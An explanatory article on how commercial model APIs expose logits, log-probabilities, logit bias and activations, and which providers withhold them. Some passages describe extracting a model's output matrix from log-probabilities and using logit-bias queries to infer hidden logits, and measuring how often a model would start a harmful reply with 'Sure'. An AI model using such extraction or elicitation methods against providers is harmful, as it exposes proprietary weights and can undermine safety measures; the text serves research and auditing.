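# Access to logits, log-probabilities and activations through commercial AI model APIs

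## What are logits, log-probabilities, logit bias and activations?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a prompt and receives an answer, usually as plain text. The network computes many numbers to produce each word of that answer, and the company decides which of them, if any, the customer may see or alter.

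Researchers want logits, log-probabilities and activations for measurements that are slow or impossible to make from text alone. Companies have reason to limit or withhold them because log-probabilities can reveal some of a model's parameters and may help a competitor imitate it.

### From text to logits

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that pass every position of a text through the same stack of layers. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the whole computation, including for GPT-type models.

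A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Using whole words would require a very large vocabulary and would fail on any new word, while using single letters would make sequences very long. Most tokenizers therefore use something in between. Common words are single tokens, rarer words are split into pieces such as "pre" or "cious", and single characters are included so that the tokens can spell anything. Vocabularies have grown considerably. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 (2019) and 201,088 for gpt-oss-20b (2025), a model whose weights OpenAI has published.

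The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training. GPT-2 adds a second vector to it to mark the token's position. The length of the vector is called the hidden dimension, which is 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b.

Each layer then does two things. The attention step scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those positions in those proportions. A mask blocks later positions, so the model cannot use them. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Both steps add their result to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the vector keeps the same number of entries from the first layer to the last.

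Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes afresh for each text it processes. Weights, by contrast, are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 24 layers for gpt-oss-20b. At 2,880 numbers per layer, the layer outputs alone come to 69,120 numbers per token. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers of 8,192 numbers each, or 655,360 per token. Attention scores and the values inside the feed-forward networks add to these totals.

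Only one vector matters directly for the next token: the last layer's output at the last position, after a final rescaling. Call it h. The output matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying a row by h, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that token's raw score, its logit. For the whole vocabulary at once:

z = Wh

In gpt-oss-20b, W has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers, or about 579 million weights. Phuong and Hutter call this matrix the unembedding matrix. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) call it the embedding projection matrix in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) call it the softmax matrix in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Not every model uses this exact equation. Kadav and colleagues note that Google's Gemma 4 passes the scores through a function that limits their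 size before turning them into probabilities.

### From logits to probabilities

A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function turns the full set of logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens might assign them logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 after the prompt "The soup is too".

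| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| salty | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| thin | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| loud | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | −3.44 |

The exponentials add up to 11.475, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. The last column holds their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities or "logprobs". A log-probability is never above zero, because no probability exceeds 1, and the closer it is to zero the likelier the token. Taking logarithms on both sides of the softmax formula shows how it relates to the logit:

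log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The subtracted term is the same for every token. Here it is log 11.475, or 2.44, so each log-probability in the table is the logit minus 2.44.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, shows real output from a model asked to label a lukewarm restaurant review. The label "Neutral" gets a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. These convert to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which leaves roughly 1 per cent for everything else. Dong describes such values as a measure of the model's confidence. That is fair, but the confidence is only about which token comes next, and a model can give a probability of 0.98 to a word that makes the sentence false.

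The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For longer passages, this product soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so it is easier to work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

### The missing constant

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit in the example gives 7, 6, 5 and 4. This multiplies each exponential, and therefore their total, by exp(5), or about 148. The factor cancels when each exponential is divided by the total, so all four probabilities stay the same.

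Log-probabilities therefore carry one fewer free number than logits. Four logits can each take any value, but four probabilities must add up to 1, so any three of them fix the fourth. Only the overall level of the logits is lost. Finlayson and colleagues recover everything else by subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability. In the example, the average is −1.94, and subtracting it gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are the original logits, all lower by 0.5.

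Because of the same cancellation, a small part of the output matrix W can't be recovered from any number of probabilities, as Kadav and colleagues point out. Subtracting one fixed vector from every row of W lowers all the logits at a given position by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For most other purposes, a full set of log-probabilities is as useful as a full set of logits.

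### Choosing a token

The model now has a probability for every token, and a sampling step draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The system appends that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, describes the forward computation as deterministic and only the sampled output as random. In practice, however, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned different probabilities for identical queries, and suggested that several copies of the model were running on different hardware.

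Customers can usually adjust the draw by setting the temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. T = 0.5 doubles the gaps between the logits, which raises the probability of "hot" from 0.644 to 0.865. T = 2 halves the gaps and lowers it to 0.455. As T approaches 0, the system always picks the most likely token, and at very high T all tokens become equally likely. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) divides the log-probabilities by T instead. This gives the same result because log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax.

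Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, only "hot" and "salty" remain, and their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, become 0.731 and 0.269. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.9 would keep three tokens here, since the original probabilities of "hot" and "salty" add up to only 0.881.

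Top-k sampling and top-k log-probabilities are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Top-k sampling limits which tokens the model may pick, while top-k log-probabilities are a list that the API reports to the customer. Requesting a list of five does not prevent the model from producing the sixth most likely token.

### Logit bias

Logit bias lets the customer add a number to the logits of particular tokens before the softmax. A bias of +2 on "thin" raises its logit from 0 to 2, the same as that of "hot".

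| Token | Logit with bias | Probability before | Probability after | Log-probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.644 | 0.414 | −0.88 |
| salty | 1 | 0.237 | 0.152 | −1.88 |
| thin | 2 | 0.087 | 0.414 | −0.88 |
| loud | −1 | 0.032 | 0.021 | −3.88 |

The bias makes "thin" more likely and every other token less likely, but the ratios between the other tokens don't change, so "hot" is still 2.718 times as likely as "salty". A bias of b multiplies a token's odds against any other token by exp(b), which is about 7.4 for b = 2. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists a range of −100 to 100 and states that the extremes should ban or force a token. This is plausible, since exp(100) is about 2.7 × 10^43.

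Developers use logit bias for routine tasks, such as restricting an answer to "yes" or "no". The bias can also change which tokens the API reports. In the interface that Carlini and colleagues describe, the system adds the bias first and then reports the k most likely tokens in the altered distribution, so a customer who sees only two tokens per position can bring another into the list by raising its bias.

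### What an API could return

An API could provide only a model's text output, or even its weights. The table lists the levels of access in between, from least to most revealing, with the amount of data at each level for a model the size of gpt-oss-20b.

| What the customer receives | Numbers per token | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | none | Black-box |
| Log-probability of the sampled token | 1 | Grey-box |
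| Top-k log-probabilities | 20, if k = 20 | Grey-box |
| All logits | 201,088 | Grey-box |
| Activations | 69,120 from layer outputs alone | Grey-box if partial, white-box if complete |
| Gradients | one per internal value of interest | White-box |
| Weights | about 20 billion, handed over once | White-box |

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an internal number changed slightly. In the soup example, raising the logit of "thin" by a tiny amount raises its log-probability by 0.913 times that amount (1 minus its probability). Carrying the same calculation back through the layers shows which activations, weights or parts of the prompt most affect a given answer.

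More numbers do not necessarily reveal more about the model. The layer outputs contain about a third as many numbers as the logits, but the last 2,880 of them, together with W, are enough to compute every logit. Each row of the table also does not always include the information in the row above it. For example, someone who has the activations but not W cannot compute the logits. Someone who has the weights and the code to run the model, however, can compute everything else in the table.

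The labels in the right-hand column follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, black-box access means sending inputs and studying outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as sampling probabilities or some activations, and the paper stresses that the degree of access varies. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model through an intermediary but cannot copy the parameters. This is a form of structured access, which means controlled use of a model without possession of its weights.

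Other authors define black-, grey- and white-box access differently, so readers need to check how each paper uses the terms. Carlini and colleagues call OpenAI's models black boxes even though their method relies on log-probabilities and logit bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an auditing paper, treats log-probability access as a separate level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an accident, uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed product's logs, system prompts and tool records, but not to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues' scheme suits commercial APIs best because it classifies access to what the network computes rather than to what the surrounding software records.

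### Reading and changing

The table lists only what a customer can read. Permission to change internal values is separate, and the method depends on the kind of value. Logit bias changes logits, fine-tuning changes weights, and steering adds a chosen vector to the activations at an intermediate layer, after which the model computes the remaining layers as usual. A company can grant either permission without the other. For example, it can report log-probabilities but refuse any logit bias, or fine-tune a model on a customer's data without ever showing the weights.

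However, a customer can use logit bias to learn about logits that the API doesn't return. Carlini and colleagues consider an API that accepts a logit bias but returns only text. In the soup example, the model answers "hot" at temperature 0. It still answers "hot" if the customer gives "thin" a bias of 1.9, but answers "thin" if the bias is 2.1. The customer can infer that the logit for "hot" is between 1.9 and 2.1 higher than the logit for "thin", and can narrow that range with more queries. A company that wants to keep its logits private therefore has to restrict logit bias as well as log-probabilities.

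## Which providers return log-probabilities today, and on what terms?

OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, returns no log-probabilities, and neither do Google's Gemini 3 models. Some cheaper or older models still do. OpenAI's main condition is now that the model must not reason before it answers. Customers control how much hidden chain of thought the model writes first with a setting called reasoning effort, which runs from "none" to "max".

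The rules for the newest OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*. Most of the evidence on other models comes from customers' reports on OpenAI's and Google's forums. The table is current as of November 2026, except where a row has an earlier date.

| Provider and model | Log-probabilities | Largest k | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | No | – | OpenAI's changelog |
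| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – | OpenAI's GPT-6 guide |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Probably, at effort "none" | 20, if the general cap applies | Inference from the guide |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | Yes | 20 | Users' tests, 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | 1 | Users' tests, 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | Yes | At least 5 | Users' tests, 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | No | – | Users' reports |
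| OpenAI GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | Yes, until 14 January 2027 | 20 | OpenAI's reference page, users' reports |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI's reasoning models | No | – | Microsoft's documentation, August 2025 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | – | Forum reply, August 2026 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Not stated | User's report, August 2026 |

The table leaves out Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and the companies that host open-weight models, so a provider's absence is not evidence that it withholds log-probabilities. The host's terms matter less for open-weight models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the models themselves.

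OpenAI's public documentation shows no way to obtain activations. The reference page for Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, lists no response field that contains activations or a full set of logits. The changelog entries from June to early November 2026 do not announce another endpoint that returns them.

### Requesting log-probabilities from OpenAI

In OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, a customer sets `logprobs` to true and can then set `top_logprobs`, the number of alternative tokens returned, to any whole number up to 20. In Responses, the newer interface that OpenAI recommends for new projects, the customer adds `message.output_text.logprobs` to the `include` list, and `top_logprobs` again sets the number of alternatives.

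Chat Completions returns log-probabilities only for tokens that the model generates. If the model refuses a request, the log-probabilities for the refusal's tokens appear in a separate list. The API has no field for prompt tokens, so a customer can't simply submit a finished text and get the probability the model assigns to it.

If the token the model picked is not among the 20 most likely, OpenAI reports a placeholder of −9999.0 instead of its log-probability, which can ruin a calculation. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, of which 49 have an average log-probability of −0.5 and one has the placeholder. The sum should be −24.5 plus the missing log-probability, but it comes out as −10,023.5.

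A researcher can replace the placeholder with an upper limit. At least 20 tokens are at least as likely as the missing one, so its probability is at most 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and its log-probability is at most −3.04. The reported probabilities usually give a tighter limit. The missing token can't be more likely than the twentieth token on the list, and if the 20 reported probabilities add up to 0.97, its probability can't be more than 0.03. The researcher still can't tell how far below the limit the actual probability is.

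OpenAI has also deprecated two features that helped customers repeat a measurement: `seed`, which made repeated requests more likely to give the same result, and `system_fingerprint`, a code that let customers notice changes to the system running the model. The reference page lists dated versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 but only undated names for the GPT-6 models, and behaviour can change under the same name. On 25 September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and advised customers to rerun any evaluations the fault had affected.

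### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities, custom temperature or custom top-p values, according to the company's changelog. It also lacks the "none" setting for reasoning effort.

For the rest of the family, OpenAI tells developers in the guide's migration instructions to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from their requests whenever reasoning effort is not "none". This applies to every request to GPT-6.1 Sol, which has no "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, which suggests that they return log-probabilities when the customer turns reasoning off, but OpenAI does not say so directly. The lack of confirmation matters because some earlier models, when tested, accepted a request for log-probabilities but failed when a customer asked for more than one alternative.

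A developer would also have to turn reasoning off, since the default effort in Chat Completions is "medium". Under the published rule, no GPT-6 model returns log-probabilities for an answer produced with reasoning.

Access can change quickly between model versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September 2026, supports the "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later at the same standard price, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but without that setting, so a customer who upgraded would have lost the apparent route to log-probabilities.

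Read alone, OpenAI's reference page can mislead readers about which models return log-probabilities, because it lists `logprobs` for the whole Chat Completions interface and warns only in general terms that support differs between models. Its example response from GPT-6 Astra has a null `logprobs` field, as does a similar GPT-5 response in Microsoft's documentation. Neither example request asks for log-probabilities, so the null values do not show whether the models can return them.

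### Users' tests of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models returned no log-probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports having to remove the log-probability setting when moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The customer had used it to estimate confidence in answers drawn from retrieved documents. Another user replied that no reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, which dates from September 2024.

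That changed with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The most detailed tests are in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, where customers compared several models through the Responses interface. Some of these tests date from March 2026 or later, because they cover a version of GPT-5.4 mini released that month.

One participant tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the sampled token when the request used `include`. When the request contained only `top_logprobs`, all four answered normally but returned no log-probabilities and no error message. With both settings, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, while the other three returned one and produced a server error when the participant requested two.

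Whether an API returns one alternative or two matters for classification. If a customer asks a model to answer "real" or "fake" and it answers "real", a list with k = 1 contains only the most likely token, which is usually the answer itself. The customer learns the probability of "real" but not how the remaining probability is divided among "fake", other spellings and other words.

The tests disagree on some details. The customer who started the thread got a server error from GPT-5.2 with `include` alone, even at effort "none", though the same request had worked until a few days earlier. The participant who tested the four models could not reproduce that failure. Another user got log-probabilities for the sampled token from the GPT-5.4 series, but an empty list of alternatives. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives for the same user, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed at 20. OpenAI was probably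 changing the system while people were testing it.

The server errors look more like a fault than a policy. When OpenAI refuses a setting on purpose, the API normally returns an explanation, such as the GPT-5 series message quoted in the thread, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mini instead returned a generic message suggesting a retry. The user who reported the GPT-5.4 mini failure asked OpenAI either to explain the refusal or to make the setting work.

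There is less evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. A participant in a third thread, *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, writes that OpenAI offers no log-probabilities when the model uses high reasoning effort, but does not report testing it with reasoning effort set to "none".

### How exact are the reported numbers?

Log-probabilities from newer models also seem to be coarser. In the GPT-4.1 thread, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave −0.02765364, −4.532695 and −5.3673315 for its three most likely tokens. In the thread's newer output, which the participant describes as typical of models such as GPT-4.1, the values below the top one were about −13.75, −17.5, −19.75 and −19.875.

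All four newer values are multiples of one eighth, apart from tiny rounding errors. If the underlying logits move in steps of 0.125, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities can only change in steps of about 13 per cent. That is adequate for telling a confident answer from a doubtful one, but too coarse for measuring a small change between two prompts.

The participant suggests that either the model computes with low-precision numbers or OpenAI reports an altered copy of the real values. The spacing would fit the first explanation, because bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, can only represent numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. But four values from one response are too few to confirm this, and OpenAI could also be rounding the numbers afterwards.

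The same participant claims, without giving a test, that OpenAI removes special tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, and then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If so, the reported values would be too high wherever a removed token was likely. For example, if the end token had a probability of 0.30 and "and" had 0.35, the API would report 0.35/0.70, or 0.50, for "and". Ratios between ordinary tokens would stay correct.

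A related complaint is that the listed probabilities can add up to more than 1, but the five in the newer output printed in the thread add up to just under 1.

### Logit bias

The reference page lists logit bias for Chat Completions, and it still worked with GPT-4.1 in 2026. In the GPT-4.1 thread, a participant added 20 to the logits of the digits 1 to 9, 15 to the logit of "0" and 5 to the logit of the decimal point, then asked for the chance that OpenAI would achieve artificial general intelligence by 2030. The model output 7.856281179787192452. The participant was showing that a bias can make a model output as many decimal places as the customer wants without making the estimate more precise.

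Access is less certain on reasoning models. In August 2025 documentation, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said that reasoning models did not support logit bias, log-probabilities, temperature or top-p. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide does not mention logit bias, either as a setting to remove or as one that works at effort "none".

### Probabilities from the Decisions API

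OpenAI's Decisions API offers a different way to get a probability from a GPT-6 model. It runs on GPT-6 Luna and answers questions that the developer defines in advance. OpenAI released it as a public beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October.

The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), describes the three kinds of answer through the example of a returned product:

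- A "predicate" is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a statement is true. A value of 0.9 would mean a 90 per cent chance that the product has visible damage.
- A "choice" is one option from a fixed list, such as refund, exchange or repair.
- A "score" places the damage on a scale that the developer has defined, using the probability of each level.

The last of these may be a weighted average, though Mynavi News does not give the formula. For example, if the levels were 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average would be 1.1. Mynavi News also does not explain how OpenAI obtains the probabilities. They could be token probabilities, either used directly or adjusted afterwards.

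For simple classification, this may replace much of what developers did with log-probabilities. A request can contain up to 400 questions, so a developer could ask for a separate probability for each label, though the probabilities might not add up to 1. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens, the same as for ordinary use of Luna, and nothing for output.

A predicate is a poor substitute for log-probabilities in research on the model itself, because it gives one number per question rather than up to 20 for every token of an answer. It also doesn't show the researcher which words the model nearly wrote.

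### Google

In 2025, Google was still encouraging developers to use log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, as Dong's guide with the restaurant review shows. By August 2026, two newer models no longer returned them through either Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, the company's other main route for developers, according to J_Kvt's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

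J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault or a decision, and whether the feature would come back. The reply was that it was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". This answers only the first question, though the word "currently" in the reply leaves room for a change. The reply covers only the 3.x series, and a forum post is weaker evidence of policy than an entry in Google's documentation would be.

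### From GPT-3 to the 2027 shutdowns

OpenAI has repeatedly offered and withheld log-probabilities. Its Completions API, through which it first sold GPT-3, continued a piece of text and could return log-probabilities. Its first chat API, released in March 2023, did not return them until late that year.

OpenAI began moving developers away from the older Completions API in July 2023, when it labelled the interface "legacy" in *GPT-4 API general availability* and said it had no plans to release new models there. On 4 January 2024, it withdrew the original ada, babbage, curie and davinci models and their variants, and offered three replacements.

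Many of the later models that return log-probabilities are being shut down too. The dates below come from the reference page, OpenAI's forum announcement *Deprecation notice*, and OpenAI's shutdown schedule for developers. The schedule also lists replacements for the models shutting down in April.

| Shutdown date | Models |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2026 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
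| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and o3 |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
| 1 April 2027 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex (replacement: GPT-6 Sol), and GPT-5.4 nano (replacement: GPT-6 Luna) |

The January date matters most for researchers because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down then. These models do not reason before answering, so they return log-probabilities without any special condition. After the shutdown, customers who want log-probabilities from OpenAI will depend mainly on reasoning models with reasoning turned off. Fine-tuned models shut down on the same day as their base models, so researchers will also lose any versions of GPT-4.1 they have trained.

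Both replacements for the April closures support reasoning effort "none". The GPT-6 guide seems to imply that people who move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Sol could still get log-probabilities. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's reference page listed no shutdown date for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini.

### Why do providers withhold them?

Neither company has explained much. OpenAI states in the changelog that Astra lacks log-probabilities and in the guide that other GPT-6 models lack them while reasoning, but gives no reason for either. The error message about reasoning models identifies which models are restricted but doesn't explain why. Google's phrase "working as intended" indicates only that the missing values are not a bug.

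In the thread about GPT-5, one user suggests that OpenAI abandoned log-probabilities because it was already calculating a separate, "fake" set to hide special tokens and mask unlikely ones. The user offers no evidence that this second set exists, and log-probabilities came back with GPT-5.1, which counts against the idea that OpenAI had given them up for good.

Protection against copying is a more plausible motive, since OpenAI changed its API in 2024 after Carlini and colleagues used it to extract part of a model. This would explain why Astra, the most capable model, returns no log-probabilities, but it explains the rule for the cheaper models much less well. If GPT-6 Luna uses the same weights at every reasoning effort, its output matrix is also the same, and allowing log-probabilities at "none" would expose it just as much as allowing them at "high".

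The reason for the rule on those models could instead be technical. OpenAI removes temperature and top-p, which only affect sampling, under the same condition, which suggests a general decision not to let customers interfere with sampling while a model reasons. Log-probabilities may also be less useful after hidden reasoning, because they describe only the last step of a longer process. These explanations could all be true, and OpenAI may have had different reasons for Astra and Luna.

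## What can be measured with log-probabilities, and what does it cost to do without them?

Researchers use log-probabilities to measure a model's confidence in an answer, score texts the model did not write, estimate how often it would produce something harmful, and detect when a provider has changed it. Customers can do some of this with text alone. Detecting changes that way costs a couple of dollars a year, but estimating the probability of a rare output can take millions of requests. Log-probabilities are less useful for measuring confidence when a model's reasoning is hidden, because the log-probability of the final answer can then leave out most of the model's uncertainty.

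### The price of sampling

A customer who can't see a probability can estimate it by sending the same prompt n times and counting how often the answer appears. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the error relative to the probability itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np))

Setting this equal to r and solving for n gives the number of requests:

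n = (1 − p) / (pr²)

For p = 0.001 and a relative error of 10 per cent, n is 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.01), or 99,900.

| True probability | Requests for a 10% relative error | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | about 100 million | about 3 million |

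The test in the right-hand column is much weaker. A researcher who sends 2,995 requests and never sees the answer can be fairly sure that its probability is below 0.001, but can't tell whether it is 0.0005 or 0.0000005.

Sampling a one-token answer to a 100-token prompt 100,000 times costs $21 at GPT-6 Sol's standard price. One request that returned the log-probability would cost about $0.0002. With 500-token answers, sampling costs $520 per prompt, or $520,000 for a benchmark of 1,000 prompts.

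Counting has the advantage that it works for anything a reader or a program can recognise in the text, whereas a log-probability applies to one exact string of tokens. A model can phrase the same harmful instructions in thousands of ways, so the probability of one phrasing may be a tiny part of the total probability of giving those instructions.

### What a list of 20 leaves out

A single request replaces 100,000 only if the API returns a log-probability for the token being measured. OpenAI returns at most 20 log-probabilities per token position, which covers about 0.01 per cent of a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-20b's.

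Suppose a safety researcher wants to know how often a model would begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". The API returns only the 20 most likely first tokens, from "I" at a probability of 0.97 down to the twentieth at 0.00002. "Sure" is not among them, so its probability could be anything up to 0.00002, and the model might start that way anywhere from 0 to about 20 times in a million such requests. Estimating a probability of 0.00002 to within 10 per cent by sampling would take about 5 million requests. The 20-token cap therefore hides the lowest probabilities, which take the most samples to estimate.

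Classification has a milder form of the same problem. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked for the probabilities of chosen labels such as "Arts" and "Sports". The API has no setting for this. Another user warned that fragments such as "S" or "Spo" can take up places on the list of top tokens. A third user asked a model to pick any of ten document types at random, and it gave "article" a probability of 67.7 per cent and "blog" 32.0 per cent. The printed output has values for only six of the ten types.

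Logit bias was once a way around the cap, but a user in the same thread reports that it no longer affects the log-probabilities OpenAI returns. That user also had trouble getting the bias to affect the answers at all.

Even a much longer list would cover only the tokens that could follow what the model had already written. If the model writes "I can't help", the list at the second position shows alternatives to "can't" after "I", but not what would have followed "Sure".

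### Confidence in an answer

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 80 per cent of answers with a score of 0.8 should be right. Researchers often measure the mismatch by expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by score and averaging the gaps between score and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers a score of 0.9 and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

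An uncalibrated score can still be useful if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

The simplest applications need only the output's log-probabilities. Dong suggests accepting a label automatically if its probability is above a threshold such as 90 per cent, and sending the case to a person if the top two labels have similar probabilities. The first rule depends on calibration. A model might be right only 70 per cent of the time when it gives a label a probability of 90 per cent, so a developer needs to check the threshold against cases with known answers.

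The best comparison of log-probabilities with stated confidence is *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), by a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kumaran gave multiple-choice questions to four models that were not reasoning: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3. For each answer, Kumaran recorded the probability of the chosen option letter, after a correction fitted on separate questions, and then asked the model how confident it was. The log-probability measure had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and question set, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated on a scale of 0 to 100 and 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in words.

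In a later step, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the log-probabilities, the rest still predicted the choice but hardly predicted correctness (a median AUROC of 0.49). On one of the two question sets, Gemma 4 reported a confidence of exactly 100 in over 98 per cent of cases.

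Asking a model to state its confidence takes only one extra question, but on this evidence the answer is a poor replacement for log-probabilities in models that answer directly. The experiment needs a probability for every option letter, so an API that returns only one alternative would not support it.

The other common substitute for log-probabilities is to ask the same question several times and check how often the answers match. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes two such methods in its survey of earlier work. *Self-consistency* takes the majority answer, while *semantic entropy* groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

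For a one-token answer from a model that doesn't reason, agreement among samples at temperature 1 estimates the same probability that the log-probability gives directly, but costs more. If 14 of 20 samples say "yes", the estimate is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10. Twenty samples are enough to flag a doubtful answer but too few to distinguish 0.95 from 0.99. For longer answers, agreement has the advantage that it can count different wordings as one answer. Neither measure detects an error that the model makes every time.

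### Scoring a text the model did not write

Many research questions concern a text the researcher chose in advance, such as the correct answer to a test question or a page of a new book. Adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens gives the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that text. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The log-probabilities are −0.693 each and add up to −6.93, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00098. Estimating that probability to within 10 per cent by sampling would take about 102,000 requests.

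Perplexity puts texts of different lengths on one scale:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The perplexity in the example is exp(0.693), or 2, which means the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, show why researchers like fixed texts. They wanted the probability that a prompt would make a model give instructions for producing a dangerous substance, and they considered three ways to measure it:

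- The probability of one specific harmful sentence takes a single run of the model, but the model might give the same information in other words.
- The probability of one revealing keyword within that sentence is just as quick to compute. It assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.
- The share of sampled answers that contain the keyword is closest to what they wanted to know, and by far the most expensive.

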